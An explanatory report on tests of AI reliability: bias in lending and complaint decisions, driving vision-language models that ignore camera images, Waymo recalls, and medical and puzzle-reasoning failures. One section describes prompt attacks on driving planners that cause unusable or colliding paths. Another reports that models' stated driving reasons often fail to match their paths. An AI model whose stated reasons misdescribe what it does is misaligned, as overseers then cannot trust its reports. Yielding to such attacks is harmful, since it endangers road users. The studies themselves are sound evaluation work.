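The "use no bias" instruction worked well on GPT-4 Turbo, but similar instructions have been unreliable on smaller models. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) took 8,373 real mortgage applications and changed only the description of the neighbourhood, from one with a large minority population to a mostly white one with similar income. Llama 3.1 8B showed the largest gap. In New York, it refused 54.7% of applications from mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods, but only 34.0% of the same applications when the neighbourhood was described as mostly white.

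Telling Llama to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Telling Qwen2.5-7B to be fair and obey the law against credit discrimination raised its gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points.

A fourth model, Mistral 7B, refused both versions almost equally often but gave different reasons. Among the New York applications it refused in both versions, it cited "Other" as the reason for 51.3% when the neighbourhood was Hispanic and 7.7% when it was white. An applicant can do little with such a vague reason. A lender that compared only approval rates would have missed this difference.

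The tests may overstate what would happen at a bank. The prompts left out credit scores, so the models may have put more weight on the neighbourhood. They also used a chat format that most of the models were not trained on, which could have weakened the anti-bias instructions. Even so, the results are a good reason to test a corrective prompt on the exact model and task before relying on it.

Wording can affect decisions too, even when no group loses much on average. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had language models rewrite US consumers' complaints about financial companies in 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different ages, education levels, incomes and places. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and a third system then decided whether each complaint deserved money. The rate of payment differed between groups by no more than half a percentage point, but two versions of the same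 complaint received different payment decisions 2.6% to 6.3% of the time.

Some rewrites may have changed the facts. Two other models checked a sample and flagged important changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of it, but the inconsistency remained among rewrites that neither had flagged. All three systems responded at least 49 times as strongly to relevant facts as to style, but some complaints still failed because of their phrasing. Rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision removed most of GPT-4o-mini's small gaps by education and income, but it did not make individual decisions more consistent.

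### What is known about failures at banks

Little public data exists on deployed systems. The experiments above used test questions and copied applications, so they cannot show how often banks or insurers give customers wrong answers or unfair decisions.

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot", Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error* reports. The bot sorted incoming calls. The bank reversed the decision in August and apologised. iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* quotes its admission that it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

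The bank had said that the bot reduced the number of calls. TechRadar's *Now that's an embarassing U-turn* reports that, according to the union, calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The bank admitted misjudging how many people it needed, but that doesn't show that the bot misunderstood customers. Call numbers from before and after the launch, and the number of calls the bot sent to the wrong place, would help to settle whether it did.

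## Do driving models that use language rely on what the cameras show?

Bank staff can check a figure before they use it, but a driverless car has to act within a fraction of a second, without anyone reviewing each decision first. A model that relies on patterns from its training instead of the camera images could do well on ordinary roads and fail when something unusual appears. To test for visual grounding, meaning whether a model relies on the images, researchers damage, remove or edit them and measure whether the model's answers or the path it plans for the car change. How a failure affects safety depends on the language model's job, because some language models never run in the car and others choose its path.

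### Where the language model sits

Engineers can use language models to label training data without using those models to drive. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) describes one such method. Software uses a recorded drive to identify what the driver did, such as braking to a halt or moving left, from three seconds before a given moment to six seconds after it. Several vision-language models then process the scene and generate possible reasons for the action, and the reason with the most agreement across the models is added to the training data. A wrong reason can still teach the driving model something false.

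A language model can also run inside the car as a slower system that gives input to a faster one. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, described such a design in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A network called the sensor fusion encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and tracks objects so the car can react quickly. A vision-language model interprets rare or complicated scenes from the camera images. Waymo trained this "Driving VLM" using Google's Gemini and its own driving data.

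Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. Even if the lanes beside it are clear, the Driving VLM can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. Another network takes the output of both parts, predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. Separate software checks that path. The full models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them.

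A vision-language-action model plans the path itself. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Waymo research model of this type that turns camera images directly into a planned path. Nvidia's Alpamayo models first write a one-sentence reason for the manoeuvre, and a second network then generates the path.

Waymo cars with the mixed design carry passengers today without a driver. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that the model in current Waymo cars combines a vision-language model like EMMA with the faster sensor network. It adds that Tesla and the British company Wayve describe their own systems in similar terms. Waymo gives no figure for how often the Driving VLM changes a car's path.

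Most of the models in the published tests are general-purpose chat models or research models that anyone can download. Their failures are a reason for caution about the technology, but they do not measure the safety of a robotaxi that also has lidar, radar and a separate check on its path.

### Answers without pictures

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 vision-language models on DriveBench, the best-known test of visual grounding in driving. The questions cover what other road users are doing, what they will do next, what the car should do, and how the car is about to steer and change speed. The benchmark has 17 settings: clean images, 15 kinds of image corruption such as fog, a splashed lens or a dead camera, and no image. Its 19,200 frames and 20,498 questions all derive from 200 moments in recorded drives and 1,261 original questions.

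In the no-image setting, the researchers gave the models completely black images. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about how a nearby object is moving. Each question had three options, so guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
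| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

People got 93.3% of these questions right with clean images. Four of the seven models did about as well without a picture as with one, so their scores are no evidence that they used it. The other three did much worse without pictures, so the pictures had been helping them. Two of those three scored below chance, perhaps because they declined to answer some questions, which would be the right response to a black image.

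Accuracy on questions about the car's own next move is harder to interpret. With clean images, the seven models answered between 23% and 36.5% of these four-option questions correctly, where guessing would score 25%. They were making so little use of the images that removing them could hardly lower their scores.

For damaged images, Xie and colleagues mainly report scores out of 100 given by GPT-3.5, which graded the models' explanations as well as their answers. GPT-4o's scores barely changed with the damage.

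| Task | Clean | Damaged (average of 15 kinds) | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| How objects are moving | 35.4 | 35.3 | 36.5 |
| What they will do next | 51.3 | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| What the car should do | 75.8 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| The car's own next move | 45.4 | 44.3 | 50.0 |

GPT-4o's steady scores in the middle column are better explained by answers that did not depend much on the images than by an ability to cope with fog and broken cameras. It scored about the same with no image at all. People's accuracy fell considerably on the damaged images, so the damage did hide useful information.

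### When "going ahead" is usually right

Most driving is in a straight line. In DriveLM, the dataset that supplies DriveBench's questions, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's next move.

Suppose a test has 1,000 scenes in that proportion: 786 in which the car goes ahead, 107 in which it turns left and 107 in which it turns right. One model always answers "going ahead", whatever the picture shows. Another uses the picture and is right three times out of four, whichever way the car goes.

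| Model | Score on the recorded mix | Score with equal numbers of each | Turns it gets right, out of 214 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "going ahead" | 78.6% | 33.3% | 0 |
| Looks at the picture | 75.0% | 75.0% | about 160 |

The model that ignores the camera images scores higher on the mix of situations in the recorded data, even though it misses every turn. Training on such data makes the problem worse, because a model can get most of the available score by learning the most common answer.

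Xie and colleagues chose their 200 moments to make the answers more balanced, but LLaVA-1.5 still kept answering "going ahead" however damaged the image was. It scored exactly 50% with and without a picture, which is what it would get by always giving that answer if "going ahead" were correct for half of the questions. Many of the questions also name the camera and give the object's position in the frame, so a model can guess from the wording how the object is probably moving.

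Weak scoring rules can also hide the problem. ROUGE-L, a common measure, scores a model's answer by the longest sequence of words it shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. If the reference is "the car is turning left", the wrong answer "the car is turning right" shares four of five words and scores 0.8, while the correct answer "it is making a left turn" shares only "is" and "left" and scores 0.36. Xie and colleagues found that a model trained on DriveLM's own data beat the others by a wide margin on ROUGE-L but scored below GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL 72B when GPT-3.5 graded the answers. They concluded that the model had mostly learned the expected phrasing from its extra training.

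A language model can also be a poor grader if it has too little information about the scene. In one example, GPT-3.5 scored an answer 86 out of 100 when researchers gave it only the correct answer for comparison. The score fell to 65 when they added the question, and to 60 when they added a description of the object.

The models could often recognise damaged images when asked. Qwen2-VL 7B identified the type of weather or lighting damage 76.7% of the time. Yet models seldom mentioned the damage unless the prompt did. When the question mentioned it, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 8 percentage points for snow and 13 for darkness, and models more often answered that they could not tell. A car needs that kind of warning, but such answers are scored as mistakes when accuracy is measured. In the conference version of the paper, Xie and colleagues propose a system that uses the models' ability to recognise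 damage to call on other tools when the images are poor.

DriveBench is good evidence that a model can score high on driving questions without relying on the camera images. It is weaker evidence about current models, because it tested models from 2023 and 2024, and none of them was steering a car. Newer benchmarks cover a wider range of conditions. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists USB, which applies 20 kinds of disturbance to unstructured driving scenes, and ObsDriveBench, which uses camera, lidar and radar recordings from real fog, rain, snow and low light.

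### Damaged images and damaged prompts

DriveBench tests models on questions about driving, but planning a path is closer to actual driving. In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) compared systems that use language with two that do not, UniAD and VAD. Each system planned the next three seconds of driving from recorded scenes. The researchers damaged the sensor data in six ways and the text prompt in five, giving 64,559 planned paths per evaluation. The table shows the percentage of paths that would have led to a collision.

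| System | Uses language | Clean | Fog | Snow | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | No | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| VAD | No | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| DriveVLM | Yes | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| OpenEMMA | Yes | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| RoboDriveVLM (cameras only) | Yes | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The language-based systems generally lost less performance when the sensors failed. UniAD's collision rate rose ninefold with motion blur, while DriveVLM's rose by about a third. However, VAD had fewer collisions than DriveVLM in fog. OpenEMMA's performance stayed steady, but even with clean images it collided more often than DriveVLM did in snow.

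The language-based systems may have been little affected by snow and blur because they were trained on a huge range of pictures. But DriveVLM also receives the car's path over the previous two seconds, and OpenEMMA receives its speed and curvature over the previous five. A system that mostly continued the car's recent motion would also be little affected by a bad image. Liao and colleagues did not test the systems without images, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

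Errors in the text prompt can make language-based systems drive worse, a weakness that UniAD and VAD cannot have because they take no prompt. Corrupting individual characters in the prompt raised DriveVLM's average path error from 0.69 to 1.83 metres and doubled its collision rate. Deleting words raised the collision rate of the camera-only RoboDriveVLM from 0.18% to 1.10%. Simulated passenger commands had a smaller effect on most systems.

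Malicious text mainly stopped the systems from producing a usable path. OpenEMMA and both basic versions of RoboDriveVLM failed to produce one in more than 2,400 cases each, over 40% of the total. Ordinary error measures leave such cases out, so an attack can even appear to make driving safer. DriveVLM's collision rate fell from 0.29% to 0.22% under attack, while 673 of its outputs were unusable. Liao and colleagues therefore multiply the relative error by a penalty:

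(error with damage ÷ error without damage) × (1 + unusable outputs ÷ all outputs).

A system that gave no usable path half the time, but was otherwise as accurate as before, would score 1.5. That penalty seems mild, since the car would have no path to follow in those cases.

The researchers rebuilt DriveVLM and OpenEMMA on a smaller base model, so the originals might do better. They were also promoting their own system, whose final version adds lidar and radar and adjusts to damaged input. That version cut the unusable outputs under attack from 2,916 to 32. How much the prompt attacks matter on the road depends on whether outsiders or passengers can change the text that reaches the planner.

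### Seeing a scene and choosing an action

A model may correctly identify what is in an image and still choose the wrong action. *Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 6,650 questions that move from objects to the whole scene to the driving decision. Two experienced drivers answered each question independently, and a third person settled disagreements. GPT-4.1, the best model overall, scored as follows.

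| Question | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Which object matters most? | 67.5 | 62.9 |
| What state is a given object in? | 73.7 | 74.4 |
| What are the weather and light like? | 92.5 | 76.7 |
| Are there special factors, such as roadworks or an accident? | 46.4 | 25.6 |
| What is the best action? | 57.0 | 49.5 |
| How safe is a proposed action? | 51.9 | 55.1 |

The low scores for roadworks and accidents matter most because carmakers hope a language model's general knowledge will help in unusual scenes. The question format, which allowed more than one correct answer, may explain some of the difficulty, but GPT-4.1 did very well on weather questions in the same format.

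Tang and colleagues then checked whether a model that did well on the earlier questions also made better decisions. For two Qwen models, the correlations between tasks were mostly between −0.2 and 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The larger model was only slightly more consistent. Individual right-or-wrong answers are noisy, which lowers any correlation, so these weak correlations do not prove that the models chose actions without using what the cameras showed.

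A test with 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes is more revealing. If a model gets 57% of single scenes right and its errors are unrelated, it should get both scenes in a pair right about 32% of the time (0.57 × 0.57). Almost every model did worse than this calculation predicted. This could happen if a model gave the same action for both scenes even when the small difference between them called for different actions. But with only 60 pairs, the shortfall was large enough to be convincing for only a few of the smaller models.

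The models' average scores were higher on roughly 1,600 questions about high-risk scenes, and most of the gain was in the leading models' decisions. This may be because the right answer is obvious when the hazard is obvious.

### Does the stated reason match the manoeuvre?

When a driving model writes "slowing for the pedestrian" before it slows down, the text appears to explain the action. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations can be trusted when they come from four models: AutoVLA, ORION, and Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5.

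They first edited the model's written reason before the model planned the path, leaving the images unchanged. For instance, they changed a reason for moving left around a truck into one for moving right. They measured the average distance between the new path and the original one, then subtracted the change that a harmless rewording caused. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras. For the last column of the table, they separately checked whether the car's path in unedited outputs ended on the side the model had named.

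| Model | Cameras blanked | Decision rewritten | Reason deleted | Path went the stated way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 2.58 m | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 3.24 m | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 3.28 m | 0.64 m | under 0.01 m | 71 of 155 |

All three models relied far more on their cameras than on the text they generated. Even for Alpamayo-1.5, which responded most to the content of its reasons, rewriting the decision moved the path only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. AutoVLA responded more when the text was removed than when its meaning was changed, and so did ORION on a second dataset.

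The last column, unlike the others, measures whether the car's path goes in the direction given in the model's stated reason. AutoVLA's path usually matched its stated reason, although changing its words had little effect. This may be because AutoVLA receives a driving instruction, such as to turn left, which can shape both the reason and the path. The Alpamayo models' paths matched their reasons no more often than chance, but the measure may be unfair to them. Their reasons often describe a small "nudge" around an obstacle, and a car that moves left around a truck and then returns to its lane may finish slightly to the right of where it started.

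The researchers also edited the pictures to remove an object named in the model's stated reason. The new reasons never described the object as if it were still there. This is good evidence that the stated reasons depend on what the cameras show, and it is a better result than DriveBench would suggest. But the new path did not always match the new reason. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from moving right to moving left, while its planned path stayed about the same.

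*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by inserting reasons for emergency braking, turning or accelerating hard in the same scene. The model produced nearly identical paths as long as it had either the images or the car's recent motion. The paper calls the written reasoning "functionally decorative".

The finding that these models use their cameras is harder to interpret because they can also plan from the car's recent motion. Manalu and colleagues describe earlier work by Song and others in which driving models still planned well after training without images, but did worse without the other text in their prompts. A car travelling straight at 50 km/h covers about 42 metres in three seconds, so a model that knows the speed can predict most of the path without images. That prediction will be wrong when a child runs into the road, but such events are too rare to affect an average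 score much.

Developers are trying to make the reasons that models state match how they drive. *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that Nvidia's method for Alpamayo-R1 includes a training reward for agreement between the two, although the version that Manalu and colleagues tested had not been through that stage of training. Such rewards encourage agreement but don't guarantee it. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking for agreement during the drive instead, which is difficult because the stated reason refers to things in the scene while the path is only a list of coordinates. The reason and the path could also agree and both be wrong, for example if a model said that the road was clear and drove ahead when it was blocked.

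### Recalls on real roads

Waymo's recall filings with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) document problems that arise in service, and none lists a language component as a cause.

In the first case, Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes set off again too early, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Drivers in Texas must not pass a school bus while it is showing its stop signals. Waymo programs its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and the software in some cars then determined that the car was blocking the bus and should move. Waymo corrected the software in all 3,067 vehicles by 17 November and reported no collisions.

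It is unknown whether the Driving VLM played a part. The stated cause was in prediction and priorities, but in Waymo's published design, the network that makes predictions also receives the Driving VLM's output. The car had evidently detected the bus, since it was stopping for it.

A later incident has a clearer immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, and it sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past, as did five other vehicles, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The worker's wrong answer can explain what happened without an error by a language model. In November 2026, NHTSA began to investigate whether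 the software correction had worked, because most of the violations under review came after it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

The second case is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 Waymo cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. In April, six cars passed ramp closure signs in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the cars had prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It updated the software in June and returned to the freeways.

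The problem came back. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. One car briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police who were slowing traffic. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its cars.

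The role of language is again unknown, but this case bears more directly on the Driving VLM, because Waymo says it uses the model to interpret rare and complicated scenes. Either the model did not recognise the closed lanes, or it did and the rest of the system gave its signal too little weight, or Waymo did not use it for this purpose. The filing for the earlier recall does not give enough detail to tell which explanation is right.

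The third case comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), in which Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they might be unable to cross. Whether a language model played any part is unknown here too. As with the school buses, the car detected the hazard but responded badly, so a test of visual grounding alone would not have revealed the fault.

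### Crash rates

The fleet in these recalls crashes much less often than human drivers do, by the available comparisons. Waymo reports more than 270 million miles without a driver in five US metropolitan areas through June 2026. It compares its crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same places.

| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes than expected |
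|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |

The first row works out to about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. With so few crashes, the exact percentage is uncertain, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be luck.

Waymo produced these figures itself, though Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review and that the company must also report its crashes to federal authorities. Quartz also reports that analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also favoured the robotaxis, by a smaller margin. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes that drivers must report to the police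 than human drivers did, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Austin was the only city in the study where Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers.

These results come from the whole system, including lidar, radar, detailed maps, the check on each path and the remote staff. Waymo described the Driving VLM in December 2025, so some of the miles, especially those in the independent study, may predate the model.

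Crash rates also leave out most of the behaviour behind the recalls. The school-bus violations in the 2025 filing and the 11 closed-lane incidents in autumn 2026 caused no collisions, so crash rates don't include them. A fleet can have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still repeatedly misjudge situations that most drivers handle easily.

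## Do these failures show a lack of understanding?

Researchers often treat a failed test as a sign that a system never understood its task. *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?* (Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau, 2026) tested 77 models on hard medical questions to find out whether they reason or only match patterns. Many open models did no better than random guessing, and even the best models struggled to get more than half right. The paper concludes that large models still have clear limits in complex medical reasoning.

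Much of the test came from a collection that keeps only questions that fewer than half of an earlier group of systems answered correctly, so low scores were likely. Llama 3.3 70B got 16.3% of the collection's MedQA questions right, below the 23% expected from random guessing. The same model, with the same medical knowledge, got 80.9% right on a more ordinary set of MedQA questions in the study by Bedi and colleagues.

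### From a wrong answer to a missing ability

The argument from failure to a lack of understanding usually has four steps:

1. The system got one version of a case right and another version wrong.
2. The change between the versions would not have troubled a competent person.
3. Therefore the system's answer did not depend on the features that make an answer correct.
4. Therefore the system does not understand the task.

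A single wrong answer may be random variation, since a small model such as MedGemma can give different diagnoses for the same text. Testers can also wrongly assume that a change to the text was harmless.

The third step is the weakest. A system can respond to the right features of a case and still go wrong later, for instance when it has to turn its advice into a letter. The last step draws a conclusion about the whole task from failure on some cases. Under this report's behavioural definition, understanding comes in degrees, so a failure that remains after all these checks counts against understanding, but only for the kind of case tested.

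How much a failure counts depends on how often a system that *did* understand would fail the same test. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(failure if it does not understand) ÷ P(failure if it does).

If a system that understands would fail 90% of the time, a system that doesn't understand can be at most about 1.1 times as likely to fail, so the failure is almost worthless as evidence of a lack of understanding. The failure can be much stronger evidence if a system that understands would fail only 1% of the time, because a system that doesn't could then be up to 100 times as likely to fail.

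### Other explanations for the same failure

Five other explanations keep coming up in the medical studies. Each predicts something that a simple lack of understanding does not.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Missing information | The system gets the case right once it has the missing fact |
| Distorting answer format | The same model gives good advice on the same case in its own words, and doctors who read the whole answer agree |
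| Training that rewards helpfulness over caution | The model rates the danger correctly, and its advice becomes safer when the prompt states how bad a missed emergency is |
| Faulty answer key | Experts who have not seen the key disagree with it |
| Failure by the human partner | The system gives good advice in the conversation, but the person does not use it |

GPT-5.2 gave unsafe advice far less often when it had the patient's full history, so missing information explains many of the errors that Auger and Scott found. This suggests that GPT-5.2 can judge urgency from a full history. But a competent clinician also notices when an important fact is missing and asks for it, and the result doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 can do this.

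The answer key matters most in the ChatGPT Health study, because its judgment about asthma is disputed. In the British trial, many people left out relevant conditions that their chatbot had mentioned. A model's ignorance of medicine cannot explain those omissions, so the human partner matters most there.

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) used the ChatGPT Health vignettes to examine whether caution explains these failures. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate prompt, for its advice. Comparing the two shows how many unnecessary referrals a model treats as equal to one missed emergency.

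ChatGPT Health had caught about 48% of the clear emergencies while sending about 10% of the other patients to hospital. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100%, with false alarms for 12% to 28% of the other patients. Yet all the models, including the GPT-5-mini that ChatGPT Health reportedly used, ranked patients well by risk, with an AUC between 0.95 and 0.99. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-emergency, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When GPT-5-mini was told in the prompt that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies with no increase in false alarms.

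Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the under-triage came from unstated priorities rather than poor medical judgment. But GPT-5-mini's ordinary advice must also have made poor use of its own estimates. A model with good judgment and the wrong priorities should have to accept more false alarms to catch more emergencies, and GPT-5-mini did not. The researchers acknowledge that priorities do not explain the whole gap, and they could not test ChatGPT Health because the January version is no longer available. The clear emergencies come from only four vignettes. On a larger set that included cases where physicians were unsure, AUC was 0.88 to 0.94.

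None of this shows that *training* made the models incautious. Without instructions, the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models in the study leaned moderately to strongly towards safety. To show that training reduced caution, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after training on people's preferences.

### What happens inside a model when it picks a letter

If the answer format explains these failures, a model should internally register the urgency of a case and then lose that information when it has to choose a letter. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, looked for this in three small open models, Google's Gemma 3 4B and 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The models read the same 60 vignettes, written in a patient's voice, with or without an instruction to answer A, B, C or D.

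The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into thousands of separate patterns called features. They selected features that respond to medical text. These features were almost always most active within the patient's description, and in all 60 cases they were inactive at the last position before the model chose a letter. The features that mainly influenced the choice at that position were most active on the multiple-choice instructions. In the two Gemma models, they accounted for over 91% of the direct influence on the letter that the researchers could calculate.

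The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell emergencies from other cases using only the model's internal activity. The table shows its AUC.

| Model | On the patient's description | Just before a letter | Just before a free-text answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95–0.96 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

Fraile Navarro and colleagues take these results as evidence that the format acts mainly where the model selects its answer. The first column suggests that information about urgency was present while the models read the case. But the signal weakened about as much before a free-text answer as before a letter, so the weakening alone cannot explain why the two formats gave different results. Qwen chose an acceptable letter 75% of the time although the classifier could not detect urgency at that point. The information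 must have reached the answer by a route the researchers did not measure, perhaps in another layer of the network.

Several other limits apply:

- The models read from left to right, and the description comes before the instructions. Activity on the description is therefore identical in both formats by design.
- The 60 vignettes are 30 cases in two versions. When the researchers held back one vignette to test the classifier, its near-twin apparently stayed in the training data, which would make the scores in the first column too high.
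- Changing the features linked to the format in Gemma 4B altered at most two of its 60 answers, so there is no evidence that those features cause the choice.
- The medical features detect that a text is about medicine. They do not show that the model knows the right level of care.
- A second tool, which translates internal activity into sentences, still found medical content in Gemma 12B just before the letter, though only as a secondary subject.
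- Nobody has shown that much larger commercial models work the same way.

The models' answers provide the study's most persuasive evidence about format. Gemma 4B got 55.0% of cases right with letters and 71.7% in free text. When the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which level of care, its accuracy with letters rose to 69.8%. The medical content was the same in every version, so most of the gap came from how the letters were assigned. Gemma 12B did better with letters, scoring 81.7% compared with 71.7% in free text. A tester who used only one format would therefore overrate one of these models and underrate the other.

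### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

AI researchers had a similar argument about puzzles in 2025. In the Apple paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* disks to another peg, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

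OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a few disks, but their accuracy fell to almost zero as the number of disks grew. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

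Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, found a serious mistake in another of the puzzles, in which pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left together. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the researchers had marked the models wrong for not solving it. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short to save space, and reported that several could write a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Lawsen admits to running too few trials for firm statistics, and the models could have memorized a program for such a famous puzzle.

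In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible river crossings and the towers with more than 12 disks but kept their main conclusion. They replied that the models usually made their first wrong move early, when they had plenty of space left. With ten disks, they reported, it came within about the first 100 of roughly 1,000 moves. They also noted that the models mostly failed at crossings with only three pairs, which take 11 moves.

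An independent test of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave each side some support. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked the model for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that the length of the answer could not be the problem. The model still failed from about eight disks. But it reliably solved river-crossing puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four.

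A solver can also understand a long puzzle and still fail it, because even someone who knows the method perfectly might make a slip once in every 1,000 moves.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

The solver's accuracy collapses even though its understanding never changes. It would fail with 12 disks 98% of the time, so failing there is almost no evidence of a lack of understanding. But it would fail an 11-move river crossing only about 1% of the time, so when the models that Apple tested failed that puzzle, it was much stronger evidence that they lacked understanding. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that those models had seen few examples of the puzzle in training.

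An abrupt drop in accuracy does not by itself show that a model is matching patterns instead of reasoning. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, its chance of completing *L* steps is *p*ᴸ, which falls steeply as *L* grows, even if the model reasons in the same way throughout. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) give this formula in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, but still treat abrupt drops as a sign of pattern matching because they argue that real reasoning should decline gradually. They found such drops when they tested six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle.

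Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a constant, independent error rate, such as one slip per 1,000 moves, fits models' real errors poorly. They propose that small errors build up in the mechanism that picks out the relevant earlier tokens, until the total crosses a threshold and the model writes a wrong token. In tests with three models and 200,000 prompts, a formula with two adjustable numbers, the noise level and the number of plausible wrong tokens, closely matched accuracy on most of eight repetitive tasks. The formula failed completely on one task, and a good fit cannot prove the proposed cause, but the results show that a "collapse of reasoning" is not needed to explain the pattern.

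If errors build up over a long task, splitting the task should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that gives each move to a separate run of the model, discards suspicious responses and takes votes until one move is far enough ahead. The system completed a Tower of Hanoi task of over a million moves without an error. Its reliability came from the design of the whole system, and testing the model on one long answer would not have shown this.

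### Proofs that nobody had written before

A model that could only repeat what it had seen should not be able to prove new theorems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked the leading models for failing to multiply consistently. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

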